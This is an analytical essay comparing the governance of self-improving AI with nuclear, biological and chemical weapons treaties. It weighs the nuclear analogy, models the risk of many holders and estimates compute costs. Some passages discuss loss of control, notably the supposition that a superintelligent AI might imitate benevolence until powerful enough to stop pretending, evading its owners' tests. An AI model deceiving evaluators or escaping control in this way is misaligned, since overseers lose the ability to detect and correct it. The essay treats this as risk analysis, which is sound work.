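# Dual-use risk from self-improving AI, and comparisons with nuclear and biological weapons governance

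## Dual-use technology, self-improving AI, and what a comparison can show

Nine states have nuclear weapons, more than eighty years after the first test. Most governments have renounced them by treaty, and nearly all have joined treaties that outlaw biological and chemical weapons. Containment has been partial, because governments have broken each of these treaties at some time and a few states never joined the nuclear one. This is still the longest experience anyone has of keeping catastrophic weapons out of most hands, and people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) often ask what it implies for that technology.

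The question matters most to those who think AI may be dangerous in a way that nuclear weapons are not. They argue that a bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which very few organisations can make, whereas an AI system requires computer chips, which companies sell, and methods that researchers have largely published. On this view, a modest system that can also improve itself might develop dangerous capabilities.

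The danger takes two forms. In misuse, a person uses an AI system to do harm, for instance to help make a pathogen. In loss of control, the system itself pursues something its operators did not intend, and they cannot correct or stop it. The two need different remedies, because access controls that keep terrorists from using an AI model do not change how the model itself behaves.

### Materials, knowledge and general-purpose technologies

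A technology is dual-use when people can use it for both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. Export-control officials use the term more narrowly, for goods with both civilian and military applications. The broader sense also covers non-military misuse, such as a poisoning by one person.

Enriched uranium is a dual-use material that fuels power stations and, when enriched further, bombs. It sits in one place, a large plant has to produce it, and a state that hands over a tonne no longer has that tonne. Dual-use knowledge, such as a published method for altering a virus that can help a vaccine maker or an attacker, is easy to copy and impossible to recall. A lack of tacit knowledge often limits its use, because written accounts do not capture the practical skill that people learn by doing. Analysts therefore ask about uplift, meaning how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing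 a harmful task compared with the other resources available to them. For example, a chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook.

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has uses across the whole economy, so a restriction strict enough to stop the harmful uses would also stop many others. AI combines physical goods (its chips), knowledge (its methods), and a general-purpose tool (the finished model), which is as easy to copy as a document.

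In *AI and the A-bomb*, the policy analysts Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that a sharp line between civil and military programmes makes the spread of nuclear weapons much easier to prevent, and that AI has no such line. A country can run reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade, whereas an AI system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist find a neurotoxin. The nuclear line is less sharp than they suggest. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons, and France extracts plutonium from spent fuel for civilian use. Inspectors can still monitor the nuclear line, though, whereas nobody has found a comparable one inside an AI model.

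### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. To make one, a company needs specialised chips, training data (a huge collection of text, code and images), algorithms (the model's design and training procedure), and engineers who can keep many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months.

Training starts with a network of billions of numbers set at random. The program takes a passage from the data and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the prediction better. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, human ratings and problems whose solutions a computer can check. The final numbers are the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and suitable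 chips can run the model.

Running a model uses its weights to produce output without changing them, and takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for training. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Running the model takes only the first two. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in training, while a 1,000-token answer needs about 2 × 10¹⁴. The training run takes as much arithmetic as thirty billion such answers. The gap narrows when a developer sets a model to work for hours on one problem, or runs thousands of copies at once, but it remains large. At two bytes each, the model's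 weights would fill 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Control therefore differs before and after training. Few organisations can pay for the training run, but far more could run the trained model if they had its weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others release open weights, which anyone may download, run and modify.

### Self-improvement

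Recursive self-improvement means that AI does part or all of the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research. The degree of automation varies. In the weakest form, a researcher asks a model to write the code for an experiment and judges the outcome herself. In a stronger form, a system proposes and runs experiments while people choose among them. In the strongest form, no human does any of the research. The word "self" is slightly misleading, since the system need not alter its own weights and may instead design and train a successor.

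The classic version of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. What Good imagined is now usually called superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He also held that human survival depended on building the first such machine early, though many later readers have drawn nearly the opposite lesson from him. His argument concerns full automation and doesn't specify how much better each generation would be or how long each would take. The speed of any explosion depends on both.

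### Three treaties and a favourite comparison

Non-proliferation means preventing a weapon or dangerous technology from spreading to more holders. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons may not make or acquire them, and the five that had exploded one before 1967 may not pass them on. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring germs and toxins for non-peaceful purposes, or the means to deliver them as weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibits states from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons, and requires states that have them to destroy them.

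Parties to such agreements want verification, a way to check that the others are complying. The best-known kind is nuclear safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that no one diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards depend on a control point, an input that is necessary, scarce and detectable enough for governments to restrict or monitor.

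AI policy has drawn on the nuclear precedent far more than the others. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Klyman and Piliero recount that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, later proposed an equivalent of the IAEA, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a counterpart to the agency that licenses American nuclear plants. By the autumn of 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) described the comparison as "now ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debates and the press. That August, *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) had drawn warnings for AI from arms control, starting with the US–Soviet test-ban talks of 1963. In October, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda 2026) asked why leading figures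 in AI so often compare it to nuclear weapons, and argued that governing AI at home is more urgent than any international framework.

### When a comparison supports a conclusion

An argument by analogy takes a result from one case and expects it in a similar one. In technology governance, this means expecting a measure that worked on one technology to work on another that resembles it. Any two things are alike in some way, so the argument holds only if the second technology shares the feature that made the measure work on the first. A likeness in that feature is a relevant similarity. Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities between AI and nuclear weapons and ten differences, but the totals don't show whether a measure that worked on nuclear weapons would work on AI. For example, both technologies evolve rapidly, yet this is not why governments were able to keep plutonium scarce.

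Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but it is hard to tell whether this means they can slow the spread of AI. The answer depends on why nuclear weapons spread slowly. Part of the reason is that every bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are large, expensive and fairly hard to hide. The comparison therefore depends partly on whether AI needs anything similar.

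Klyman and Piliero stress the differences elsewhere but accept that the comparison holds here. Frontier models need advanced chips, few actors have enough of them, and the United States and China together controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power in 2024. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers, argues instead that AI has no excludable input, meaning none that its owners can keep from others. It cites large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, predicts that the few firms that dominate chip production will eventually lose their lead, and notes that better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

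Smuggling by itself is weak evidence for the critics' side, since nuclear technology leaked too and the bomb still spread slowly. A Pakistani network sold centrifuge designs and parts to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The argument about algorithms is much stronger, because the amount of computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for a simple bomb is set by physics and has barely changed in decades. A government that controls chips can therefore delay a newcomer, but the delay for any fixed level of capability shrinks over time. The critics nearly concede this when they describe export controls as a window of time before competitors catch up.

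All of that concerns newcomers who want to train a frontier model. If "spread" means copies of a finished model, the inference fails much earlier. Klyman and Piliero observe that once a developer publishes the weights, little can stop their further use, and users can cheaply remove the built-in restrictions with some additional training. The nuclear record contains nothing like a weapon that anyone can duplicate by copying a file. Chip controls might still limit how many copies a person can run.

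Physical constraints only partly explain why nuclear weapons spread slowly. Many states that could have built a bomb decided not to, for reasons of alliance, cost and reputation. To the extent that those decisions slowed the spread, the scarcity of chips is irrelevant, and the inference to AI holds only if governments want restraint for comparable reasons. The comparison therefore supports a narrower claim, roughly that states controlling the supply of advanced chips can probably hold back new developers of frontier models for a while, if they agree that they want to.

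When an analogy fails, we lose one reason to believe its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. The case of published weights therefore doesn't prove that no one can govern AI. The alternatives need the same test. The critics in AI Frontiers would rather follow bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for air travel. Those standards hold partly because a country can refuse to let a foreign airline land if its safety falls short. But AI models arrive over the internet, and few countries are set up to block them.

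### What researchers use the nuclear precedent for

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works to find out how they use nuclear history, since not everyone who invokes it wants to copy nuclear policy. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, screened their titles, abstracts and introductions, and added further works from their reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued for extending existing law to AI-enabled weapons. These rules suit a search for lessons, but they leave little room for writers who think there are none, so the review cannot show how widely scholars accept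 the comparison.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas:

- the early development of a transformative technology, with most attention to the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed plans for international control after the war;
- security and strategy between rival powers, including arms races, deterrence and the restriction of key inputs;
- international institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is both the favourite model and a favourite target;
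- domestic safety regulation, which borrows from the oversight of nuclear power plants.

She finds the literature on domestic regulation quite optimistic, and the test of relevant similarity may explain why. A nuclear plant operator and an AI company are both identifiable firms that answer to a government able to license, inspect and fine them, and nuclear safety regulation works through that relationship. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" face more criticism. Critics cite the IAEA's trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring software that changes every few months.

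Her central finding is that scholars use the analogy in ways that do not require AI and nuclear technology to be much alike. One is to borrow concepts such as deterrence and stability, which nuclear strategists spent decades working out and AI researchers adapt. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal modelled on mutual assured destruction, states would refrain from seeking dominance through superintelligence because rivals could attack their AI infrastructure. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, defends this kind of borrowing by arguing that no other body of strategic thought is as rich as deterrence theory.

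Comparisons can also help people anticipate problems. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to place atomic energy under an international authority, failed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve the American lead. Designers of AI agreements can expect the same reaction to any scheme that locks in one country's advantage. Differences between the technologies can also reveal problems. For example, inspectors can't use a method that relies on counting physical material to inspect software.

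The comparison can also widen the range of options considered. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the basis of the Baruch Plan, would have given an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Senior officials of a great power took that proposal seriously, which makes it easier to discuss an idea as drastic as an international monopoly over computing resources.

Hatz is right that these uses of comparison don't require close similarity, but they depend on similarity more than they seem to. Expecting a borrowed concept to work in a new setting is a prediction about that setting. The deterrence that "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" requires, for example, depends on each side seeing what the other is doing. The Modern War Institute essay recounts how British and American weather aircraft with special paper filters collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet bomb test, and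 expresses doubt that anything equivalent will reveal the first superintelligence or the start of a self-improvement loop. Likewise, the Baruch Plan is a warning only for agreements that rivals would distrust for the same reasons. Only the use of comparisons to widen the range of options requires almost no similarity, and it proves the least, since the great powers discussed the Baruch Plan but never adopted it.

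### Critics and the Manhattan Project framing

Critics of the comparison mostly worry about its effect on policy. Critics writing in AI Frontiers argue that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes its position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. A policy designed to prevent first acquisition may therefore not suit AI, which may have no such threshold, although the critics accept that superintelligence could create one. They also argue that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes effort away from more practical measures.

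Others object to the kind of disaster that the nuclear comparison suggests. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today’s AI Threat*, from 2024, argues that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack revives the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. It suggests nuclear winter, the slow and uncertain cascade of climate and food failures after a nuclear war, as a closer model. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) suspects that the comparison is too reassuring, because people who invoke the nuclear arms race know that it was managed and assume without noticing that AI will be too. The Modern War Institute essay identifies a difference that matters particularly for loss of control. Nuclear security requires controlling people, whereas AI safety also requires controlling an intelligent system that might outwit its makers, a problem on which the history of weapons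 governance offers little direct guidance.

Hatz answers that such critics overlook the uses of the comparison that do not depend on similarity. This is a good defence of the scholars she reviewed, but a weaker one of officials, who use the comparison with fewer qualifications. The clearest case is the Manhattan Project. In 2024 a US congressional advisory commission on relations with China recommended a programme modelled on that wartime effort to build the bomb, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons counts this framing among the least examined parts of the nuclear analogy, and among those that misdirect policy. She argues that the US government needs time and space to deal with the many threats from advanced AI, both of which a race reduces.

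The test supports her view. The Manhattan Project succeeded as a state programme with one customer and an unmistakable goal, a nuclear explosion. Private companies lead AI development, and there is no agreed end point. The history also carries a warning that the slogan omits. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), fear of a Nazi bomb helped drive the American sprint, but Hitler had decided against a similar effort in June 1942, after his advisers estimated that a weapon would take three or four years. American leaders could not have been sure of that at the time, so the episode does not show that they were foolish to hurry, but it does show that a country can keep racing long after its rival has dropped out.

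Gibbons accepts part of the analogy. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide more or less alone to release a model that others might later use to harm millions. She thinks the comparison helps insofar as it draws attention to this concentration of power, even though the harm from releasing a model is less direct.

### One history

Even a comparison that passes the test relies on a single history. Hatz raises this concern, drawing on several of the works she reviewed, and notes that there is only one nuclear case, the surviving record may be biased, and history provides no counterfactual. Nobody can know how many nuclear powers there would be without the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or say with confidence how much of the absence of nuclear war is due to deterrence and how much to luck. With one case and several plausible causes, the claim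 about what caused the nuclear outcome is often the weakest step in a nuclear analogy, even before the analogy is applied to AI.

Biological and chemical weapons add two more cases. The chemical convention has inspectors and the biological one has none, so comparing them gives some evidence of what inspection adds. That evidence is limited because the two kinds of weapon also differ in how useful armies have found them and in how easily a state can hide the work.

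## The argument that available chips and published research make dangerous AI possible

Lessons from weapons governance are urgent only if AI could give many people the power to cause a catastrophe. The reasoning behind that fear predates today's AI models. Writers developed much of it for other technologies, and they have disagreed about how the catastrophe would happen.

### From Joy's essay to cheap AI

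In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". According to The Register (2000), his main worry was destructive self-replication arising from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He thought these technologies were more dangerous than twentieth-century weapons because they would not need large facilities or rare materials, so knowledge could be enough. He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" (quoted in Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology*). Joy wanted scientists to start working on prevention at once. He thought the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss arms control, had started about fifteen years too late, in 1957.

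Some readers compared the essay to Albert Einstein's 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of a nuclear bomb. The comparison also suggests a risk in such warnings, because telling officials that a technology confers enormous power can make them want it. Einstein asked the government for "watchfulness, and if necessary quick action", according to a reply to Joy in *The Invisible Future*, and the government went on to build the bomb.

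The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008) put AI at the centre of the argument in a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that the raw materials for AI, unlike plutonium and enriched uranium, were already in phones, wristwatches and dishwashers, and that humanity lacked only the knowledge to build dangerous AI. He compared this to a world in which lumps of enriched uranium, each too small for a chain reaction, had powered cars and ships before the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. He also argued that better hardware reduces the understanding a builder needs, because brute force can replace insight. He joked about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months.

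He sorted the responses by how many people would have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if a single small group defects, and he considered all such strategies unworkable. A majority strategy, such as legislation that most developers obey, can work even if some defect, but it may take decades. A local strategy needs only one team with enough talent and money to complete a particular task.

Whether cooperation by a majority is enough depends on how much harm one defector can do. Yudkowsky argued that before nuclear and biological weapons, most people cooperated, and those who did not could cause damage but not a global catastrophe. Relying on a majority would work for AI only if the first powerful AI could not cause a catastrophe by itself and a majority of safe AIs could protect people from a few unsafe ones. In the worst case, one AI could destroy humanity despite the others, and no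 AI could stop researchers from building more, so they would continue until they built one that did. Yudkowsky thought this combination unlikely, but he also thought that whether a single defector can cause a catastrophe depends on the technology itself, and that no law could change this.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a history in which nuclear weapons needed no scarce material. In his scenario, Szilard realises in 1933 that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. He could ask his colleagues to stop publishing, but few would agree without a reason, and giving the reason would spread the secret. If the American government closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery.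 After the first cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. In Bostrom's optimistic version, society survives without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, and the police execute people on the spot for having the forbidden materials.

Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and easy to use that the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely under present conditions. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The present conditions are that states cannot reliably stop every small group from acting, that the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and that human motives vary widely. Some people, whom Bostrom calls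 the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. A more destructive technology can be harder to use and still be a Type-1 vulnerability.

Bostrom leaves open whether such a technology can be discovered, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none can. His thought experiment explains well what would follow from a weapon that was easy to make, but it gives no evidence that AI will provide one.

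By 2025 the argument concerned AI models that people could already use. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warned that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause catastrophe. A related argument that year was that better algorithms keep making any given ability cheaper, so a model that can help design weapons would at first be limited to a few rich laboratories, but many others could later afford one, even if no laboratory ever released its weights. Such a model would lower the cost of some weapons more than others. Someone who gets free expert advice on nuclear weapons still has to pay for enrichment, whereas expertise is a large part of what a biological weapon requires. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it grew was a harmless vaccine strain, which a competent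 adviser might have noticed.

### The premises and their two readings

Put together, these texts give an argument with five premises:

1. Dangerous AI requires only chips, knowledge and skill.
2. All three are spreading.
3. AI labour or self-improvement can turn a small base of chips and skill into a large capability.
4. Among many holders of that capability, some will misuse it or lose control of it.
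5. Defence will not keep up.

If all five premises hold, catastrophe becomes likely unless people stop dangerous AI from spreading or make those who have it less likely to cause harm. The conclusion depends on every premise, so someone can reject it by doubting just one, for instance because they expect defenders to have better AI.

In the misuse reading, the danger comes from malicious holders, and a more obedient AI makes them more dangerous. Well-meaning holders are also dangerous in the loss-of-control reading. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, attributed this danger to the AI's indifference to people. A superintelligent system pursuing almost any goal might find other uses for the resources humans need to survive. It might also imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, so a careful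 owner could test it honestly and still miss the problem.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, the physicist Nielsen (2024) argues that the main question is how much power an AI system confers, whether on its user or on itself, rather than whether humans lose control of it. An obedient superintelligence working for Aum Shinrikyo could also do enormous damage, so it does not follow, as some people conclude, that all will be well if AI systems do not go rogue. He is right about the size of the danger. But many more people may cause such damage by losing control of a system than by misusing it, because any developer can make a mistake and very few people want mass death.

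The risk of misuse depends on how many people have access, while the risk of loss of control depends more on the number of separately trained or heavily modified systems, since a thousand companies that run the same weights share the same faults. In the scenario that Yudkowsky considered most likely in 2008, only one system effectively counts, because the first AI to pass some threshold of self-improvement either destroys humanity or, if it is safe, prevents a hostile AI from doing so. The spread of chips and knowledge would still matter in that scenario, because a developer with more rivals has less time to make the first system safe.

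### Ingredients, their spread and what AI adds

The first premise is true in a weak sense, because nobody needs a radioactive metal to train a model, but the number of chips a developer needs also matters. Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected in 2010 that AI was mainly a software problem awaiting new insight. Companies instead built today's frontier models largely by adding computing power, so the chip in a dishwasher is much further from dangerous AI than the 2008 chapter implied. The premise would be well supported if a small outside team with published methods and a modest budget could reproduce an ability that evaluators consider dangerous. If doing so required a large data centre, chips would be more like an enrichment plant than like Bostrom's glass and batteries. For people who only want to run a finished model, whether the premise holds depends mainly on who can get the weights.

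One could test the second premise by measuring how long an ability takes to spread from the first laboratory to the tenth and the hundredth group, and at what cost. Such figures would show that the ingredients are spreading, but not that small groups are becoming more destructive. The economist Robin Hanson makes this objection to Bostrom in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He writes that many people in technology believe guns, germs, aircraft and hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but that he has seen no data series showing this for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapon lethality in 2018. The index rises ever more steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons score about the same per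 dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

This is a serious objection to anyone who treats the spread of destructive power to individuals as an established trend. Cars, fertiliser and pesticides reached enormous numbers of people, and none of them let one person devastate a civilisation. The objection is weaker against Bostrom, who worries about a single discovery that breaks with the past. Even if individuals' destructive power had not grown before 1933, nuclear weapons could still have turned out to be easy to make. By the same reasoning, though, the historical record is not evidence that a sudden break will happen, so the evidence has to come from what particular AI systems enable people to do.

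The third premise is that modest resources could produce large effects. Many copies of a trained model can work at once, so a group that could never hire a hundred specialists might be able to run a hundred copies of a model. How far self-improvement could multiply this effect is a separate and harder question. Nielsen takes seriously the objection that intelligence usually isn't what limits science. Researchers cannot deduce everything from first principles, and some facts take years to observe, so an army of super-Einsteins might help surprisingly little. He expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks and then run into new ones.

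AI labour could make a small group capable of causing a catastrophe without helping it catch up with larger rivals. If AI researchers make everyone ten times as productive, a laboratory with a thousand times as many chips as the group keeps its advantage. A terrorist needs only the absolute gain in capability, but whether defenders stay ahead depends on how much the terrorist gains relative to them. Trials could measure both effects by giving a small team and a large one the same AI assistance, keeping each team's supply of chips fixed, and comparing what they could build.

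### Many holders with a small chance each

The fourth premise sounds obvious, and a little arithmetic shows where its force comes from. Let *p* be the chance that one holder causes a catastrophe in a given year. That holder gets through the year without one with probability 1 − *p*. If there are *N* holders and they act independently, all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at 1 in 100,000, the results are:

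| Number of holders | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Each holder poses the same small risk in every row, but the total risk grows with the number of holders. It is negligible with ten holders and close to ruinous with as many holders as a medium-sized city has residents.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the real one, and the nuclear record is too short to settle it. States have held nuclear weapons for roughly 500 years in total, counting each state's years separately, and none has used one in war since 1945. By a standard statistical rule, that record is compatible with a yearly chance per holder as high as about 0.6%. Showing with the same confidence that the chance was below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 such years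 without a catastrophe.

The formula also assumes that the holders' risks are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a widely used model has a flaw that gives every holder a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and that without the flaw there is no risk. The average risk per holder is still 1 in 100,000, but the total for 100,000 holders is about 10% instead of 63%, because the flaw affects either all of them or none. This matters most for loss of control, where many holders may run the same system. Dependence can also raise the total, for example when one attack inspires others.

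Most holders of a powerful model would neither know how to cause a catastrophe nor want to. If 100 of the 100,000 holders carry all the risk, at 1% a year each, the total risk is still about 63% a year. Removing half of all holders at random would lower it only to about 40%, while keeping the model from those 100 would eliminate it. Bostrom proposes measures of this kind for biology, such as background checks for laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored companies supply DNA, so that not everyone can buy a synthesis machine. A developer that doesn't release its model's weights and watches for dangerous requests is doing something similar. Both approaches depend on recognising dangerous people, or at least their behaviour, in time.

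A constant *p* is also unrealistic. The first holders of an expensive technology are usually governments and large companies, which vet their staff and have much to lose. As the price falls, cults and lone extremists can get it too, which may raise the average *p*. Policing and better defences lower it. If the police stopped nine plots in ten, the total yearly chance for 100,000 holders would fall from 63% to 9.5%. But keeping the total at 0.01% while the number of holders grew from ten to 100,000 would require *p* to fall ten-thousandfold, to one in a billion.

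Fear of retaliation or prison deters most states, companies and criminals, and most have no use for a catastrophe anyway. Threats do little to stop the "apocalyptic residual", the few actors who would cause a catastrophe even if they would suffer greatly themselves, or attackers who expect to stay anonymous. Threats also cannot deter AI developers from errors they don't know about, although the prospect of liability may encourage more testing.

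With these corrections, the total could be far lower than the table suggests, or higher. Even so, a risk too small to notice in one holder may be intolerable across many, so good behaviour by a few leading companies is weak evidence about a world with thousands of holders. Better estimates would need counts of attempted misuse per user and serious control failures per system, and data on how often someone stopped them before they caused harm. Researchers would have to estimate the worst outcomes by extrapolating from smaller ones, which is uncertain because a person who can commit fraud with an AI model may be far from able to start a pandemic.

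### Attack and defence

Yudkowsky thought that defence generally requires more sophistication than attack. Guns preceded bullet-proof vests by centuries, armies used smallpox as a weapon before there was a vaccine, and no shield can deflect a nuclear explosion. These cases show that the matching defence often arrives late or never, but societies without it are not necessarily helpless, since they also rely on police, quarantine, walls and the threat of retaliation. Yudkowsky acknowledged the role of retaliation when he wrote that a balance of terror protects nations from nuclear attack. That balance requires an enemy with something to lose, so the spread of such power to small groups would be worse than its spread to a few more states.

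Defenders also get AI, and usually sooner. A developer can give software companies access to a new model before the public has it, so that they can find and repair flaws in their products. One repair then protects everyone who installs it, and the defenders, who include most governments and large firms, have far more chips than any terrorist. Cheaper computing has sometimes helped defenders more than attackers. Adding one binary digit to an encryption key doubles the work for someone trying every possible key but adds almost none for the user, so faster computers for everyone favour the user, provided that the cipher has no flaw an attacker could exploit.

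Other attacks take far fewer resources than the defence against them. A drone costing tens of thousands of dollars can force an army to fire a missile costing far more. Defenders of a computer network have to find every unpatched machine, including old ones in hospitals and factories that nobody has updated for years, because an attacker needs only one. After a single release of a pathogen that spreads between people, a vaccine has to reach billions. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed extraordinarily fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, and much of the world waited considerably longer.

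A head start therefore helps only if it lasts longer than it takes to build and install a countermeasure. If a dangerous ability takes two years to spread from the leading laboratories to many other holders, a countermeasure that takes five years will arrive too late. The balance between attack and defence will differ between fields, and perhaps between countries, so a general claim that either will win is probably too coarse. Nielsen makes a similar point about "recipes for ruin", his term for cheap and simple instructions with which an ordinary small group could do catastrophic damage. Whether a recipe is deadly can depend on how much immunity a population has or which technology people developed first. He also fears that almost no defence may be possible against some recipes, in which case the only protection would be not to discover them.

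Loss of control weakens the defenders' case further. Yudkowsky's majority strategy assumes that most AIs are safe. If defenders train their systems by the same methods as everyone else, the systems guarding a network may have the same faults as the one attacking it. The leading laboratory's advantage also doesn't help if the system that escapes control is that laboratory's best model.

Exercises in which both sides use the same model could show how much it helps each of them, and records of how quickly organisations install fixes could show whether early access helps much. Evidence about the most extreme attacks will probably remain limited. Nielsen points out that a route to catastrophe that a person can describe in detail does not take superhuman intelligence to find. He adds that a convincing warning may lead people to prevent the event it predicts, and that those who know of a plausible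 route have good reason not to publish it. These are fair explanations for the lack of detailed proof, but such proof would also be lacking if no such route existed.

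## How widely available the necessary hardware is

By May 2026 the world's AI computing power equalled that of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026). The H100 is a 2022 chip that analysts use as a standard unit, and anyone with a credit card can rent one. Whether that makes dangerous AI widely available depends on whether the renter wants to train a frontier model, match the frontier of a year ago, modify a model with open weights, or only run one. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while running a small open model takes a gaming computer.

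### What a given number of chips can do

A chip rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, achieves perhaps 40% of that in training, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. It therefore does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 1.26 × 10²² in a year. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes

10²⁴ ÷ (1.26 × 10²²) ≈ 79 chip-years.

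A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 29 days on 1,000 chips. On 16 chips, which fill two ordinary servers, it takes about five years, and the model would be badly out of date when it was finished. The same 16 chips can complete a run of 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the size, in about 18 days.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, converts such figures into dollar costs by multiplying chip-hours by the hourly rent. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the larger run costs about $1.4 million and the smaller one $14,000. The table uses the same assumptions for all four aims.

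| Aim | Example | Compute (FLOP) | Chips and time | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 for 145 days | $700 million |
| Match a recent frontier | Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,000 for 84 days | $8 million |
| Modify an open model heavily | 17 billion extra tokens for a model with 100 billion weights | 10²² | 16 for 18 days | $14,000 |
| Run a very large open model | Kimi K3 | depends on use | about 16 | $32 an hour |

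Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. Its compute is an outside estimate, since leading developers rarely disclose theirs, and newer models may well have used more. The rent in the table is roughly consistent with Poleg's estimate in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. A newcomer would also have to pay for experiments. These took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, including what it needs to serve its customers.

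Matching an earlier frontier is far cheaper. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 with open weights in January 2026. It scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, against 147 for xAI's Grok 4 and 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. Moonshot roughly equalled these two leading American models about half a year after their release, with a little over 1% of Grok 4's compute and about 9% of GPT-5's. Some of the difference in compute probably reflects inefficient training at xAI rather than progress since then, and Epoch AI labels the compute estimates for both American models speculative. But even if Moonshot's total cost, including experiments and salaries, was ten times the rent in the table, many companies and almost any government could pay it.

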